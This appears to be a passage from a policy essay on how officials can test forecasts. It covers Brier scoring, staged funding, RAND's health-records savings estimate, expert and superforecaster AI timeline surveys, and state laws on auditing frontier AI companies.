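Scoring gives forecasters a reason to be accurate. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If Calder gives a 90% chance that six million homes will have a meter by 2035 and they do, its score is 0.01. If they don't, it is 0.81. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, so a company that is confident and wrong does much worse than one that admits it doesn't know. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how the company Good Judgment uses such records to pick its "superforecasters", and cites research that found these people stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions.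 A ministry could keep similar records for its suppliers, but it would have to insist on a date and a probability, which executives rarely volunteer.

Finally, officials can commit money in stages. The water minister might pay for meters in 20,000 homes chosen by lottery, compare their water use with that of other homes, and write down beforehand how much water the meters must save to release the next payment. She can also make the vendor lose money if it exaggerates, as Ohio's regulators did with data centres by requiring them to pay for most of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it. Committing money in stages takes longer, and it doesn't suit projects such as transmission lines, which deliver no power until they are complete.

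### The RAND forecast under these checks

RAND's 2005 estimate of $77 billion a year from electronic health records would have passed some of the checks easily.

| Check | What an official would have found before the 2009 law |
|---|---|
| Funders and method | Both published, including the models and data |
| Range | One average figure, though reports of the same saving varied widely |
| Potential or forecast | A potential estimate, as RAND's researchers wrote themselves |
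| Similar past projects | Telecommunications and retailing, plus the hospitals where the software had worked |
| Track record | A 15-year forecast that nobody could yet score |
| Staged decision | Possible, but Congress wanted to spend quickly in a recession |

The fourth row shows the most serious failure. RAND's researchers had treated reports of no benefit as evidence of poor implementation, so they would probably have estimated large total savings whether or not the average hospital saved money. In terms of Bayes' rule, the probability of a large estimate was close to 1 in both cases, so the estimate should hardly change an official's mind.

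The Treasury's cost adjustment would not have caught this. RAND expected hospitals and doctors to spend about $115 billion over 15 years. Tripling that, as the adjustment does for a risky software project, gives $23 billion a year, still well below the $42 billion average annual saving RAND expected. If only four in ten providers had obtained the savings, though, the average would have been about $17 billion a year, and the investment would have lost money at the tripled cost.

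RAND's industry-funded forecast has a more mixed record than its reputation suggests. It predicted how many hospitals would adopt the software more accurately than the independent Congressional Budget Office did, even though RAND had not assumed a subsidy. It was wrong about what hospitals would gain from the software, an error that counting installations could not reveal.

### Independent forecasters on AI

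AI forecasts are the best evidence that independence does not guarantee accuracy either. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters. Philanthropies have funded its work, with much of the money coming from a foundation concerned about AI risk, so its funders also have views on AI, though they don't sell it.

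The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about AGI. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters gave 2047. A year before the survey, Anthropic had told the White House to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

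The gap is a little wider than these dates suggest, because the 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the even-odds date to somewhere between 2050 and 2065. But Anthropic was also forecasting something different, a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, which could exist for years before AI outperformed nearly all professionals in every office job at a reasonable price.

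Earlier panels of forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, who had earned that title through accurate geopolitical forecasts, how well AI would do by mid-2025 on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The institute reported in September 2025 that experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that occurred, and superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. Superforecasters had also put the chance of AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 2%, but AI reached that standard in July 2025. In another of the institute's studies, most biosecurity experts thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but it had already done so early in 2025.

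The 2026 panel repeated the error. Its survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The same day, METR added a warning to its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so forecasters may soon be unable to score this question.

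Forecasting questions can also mislead. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* complained about a question on AI progress by 2030. The institute had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later classify events, but reported their answers as the probabilities of the events themselves. It then corrected its report. The AGI question has a similar form, because it depends on whether a majority of panellists will agree.

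Moving the panel's dates earlier by some fixed amount would probably not help, because forecasters' errors and revisions have not all gone in one direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that well-known forecasters brought their dates forward in 2023 and 2024, almost all of those who changed them in 2025 pushed them back, and everyone who changed them in the first months of 2026 brought them forward again. Still, the institute's panel answered before most of the year's results in mathematics, so its forecast is probably already outdated.

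The company leaders have been more accurate about what AI can do, while the consultancies' forecasts of economic gains have so far run ahead of the statistics. Officials can use this difference when deciding what to fund. Work that is cheap and slow to set up, such as hiring people who can test advanced models, makes sense on either timeline, since even the panel's median expert saw a substantial chance of AGI by 2039. A €20 billion programme of computing centres depends much more on whose date is right, so there is a strong case for paying for it in stages.

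### Checking what only the company knows

Outside forecasters work mainly from public information, while the leading AI companies have stronger, unreleased models. Scoring the forecasts cannot correct this disadvantage.

California took up this problem after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits for the largest models, in September 2024. He asked three academic leaders for advice instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their models to a common standard and report harmful events after release, and the state would create ways to "independently verify safety claims and risk assessments". Outside evaluators and whistleblowers would get legal protection. One of the three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist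 Fei-Fei Li, had co-founded an AI company, World Labs, so the first of the checks applies here too. The proposals would nonetheless subject the claims of companies like hers to more scrutiny.

Bommasani and colleagues draw partly on the history of energy policy, which offers a good reason to protect employees who speak up. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in 2023 that most of the global warming projections made by Exxon's scientists from the late 1970s proved accurate, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain such projections were. Governments therefore heard a less accurate forecast than the one Exxon had. Independent climate scientists reached the same results as Exxon's, but nobody outside an AI company can repeat its tests on an unreleased model.

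Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. It does not require outside audits. Illinois added that requirement in July 2026, and the first annual audits are due in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An audit can establish whether a company's earlier statements about its own models were accurate, though not what AI will do in 2035. Officials need that record to decide how much to believe the company's next statement.
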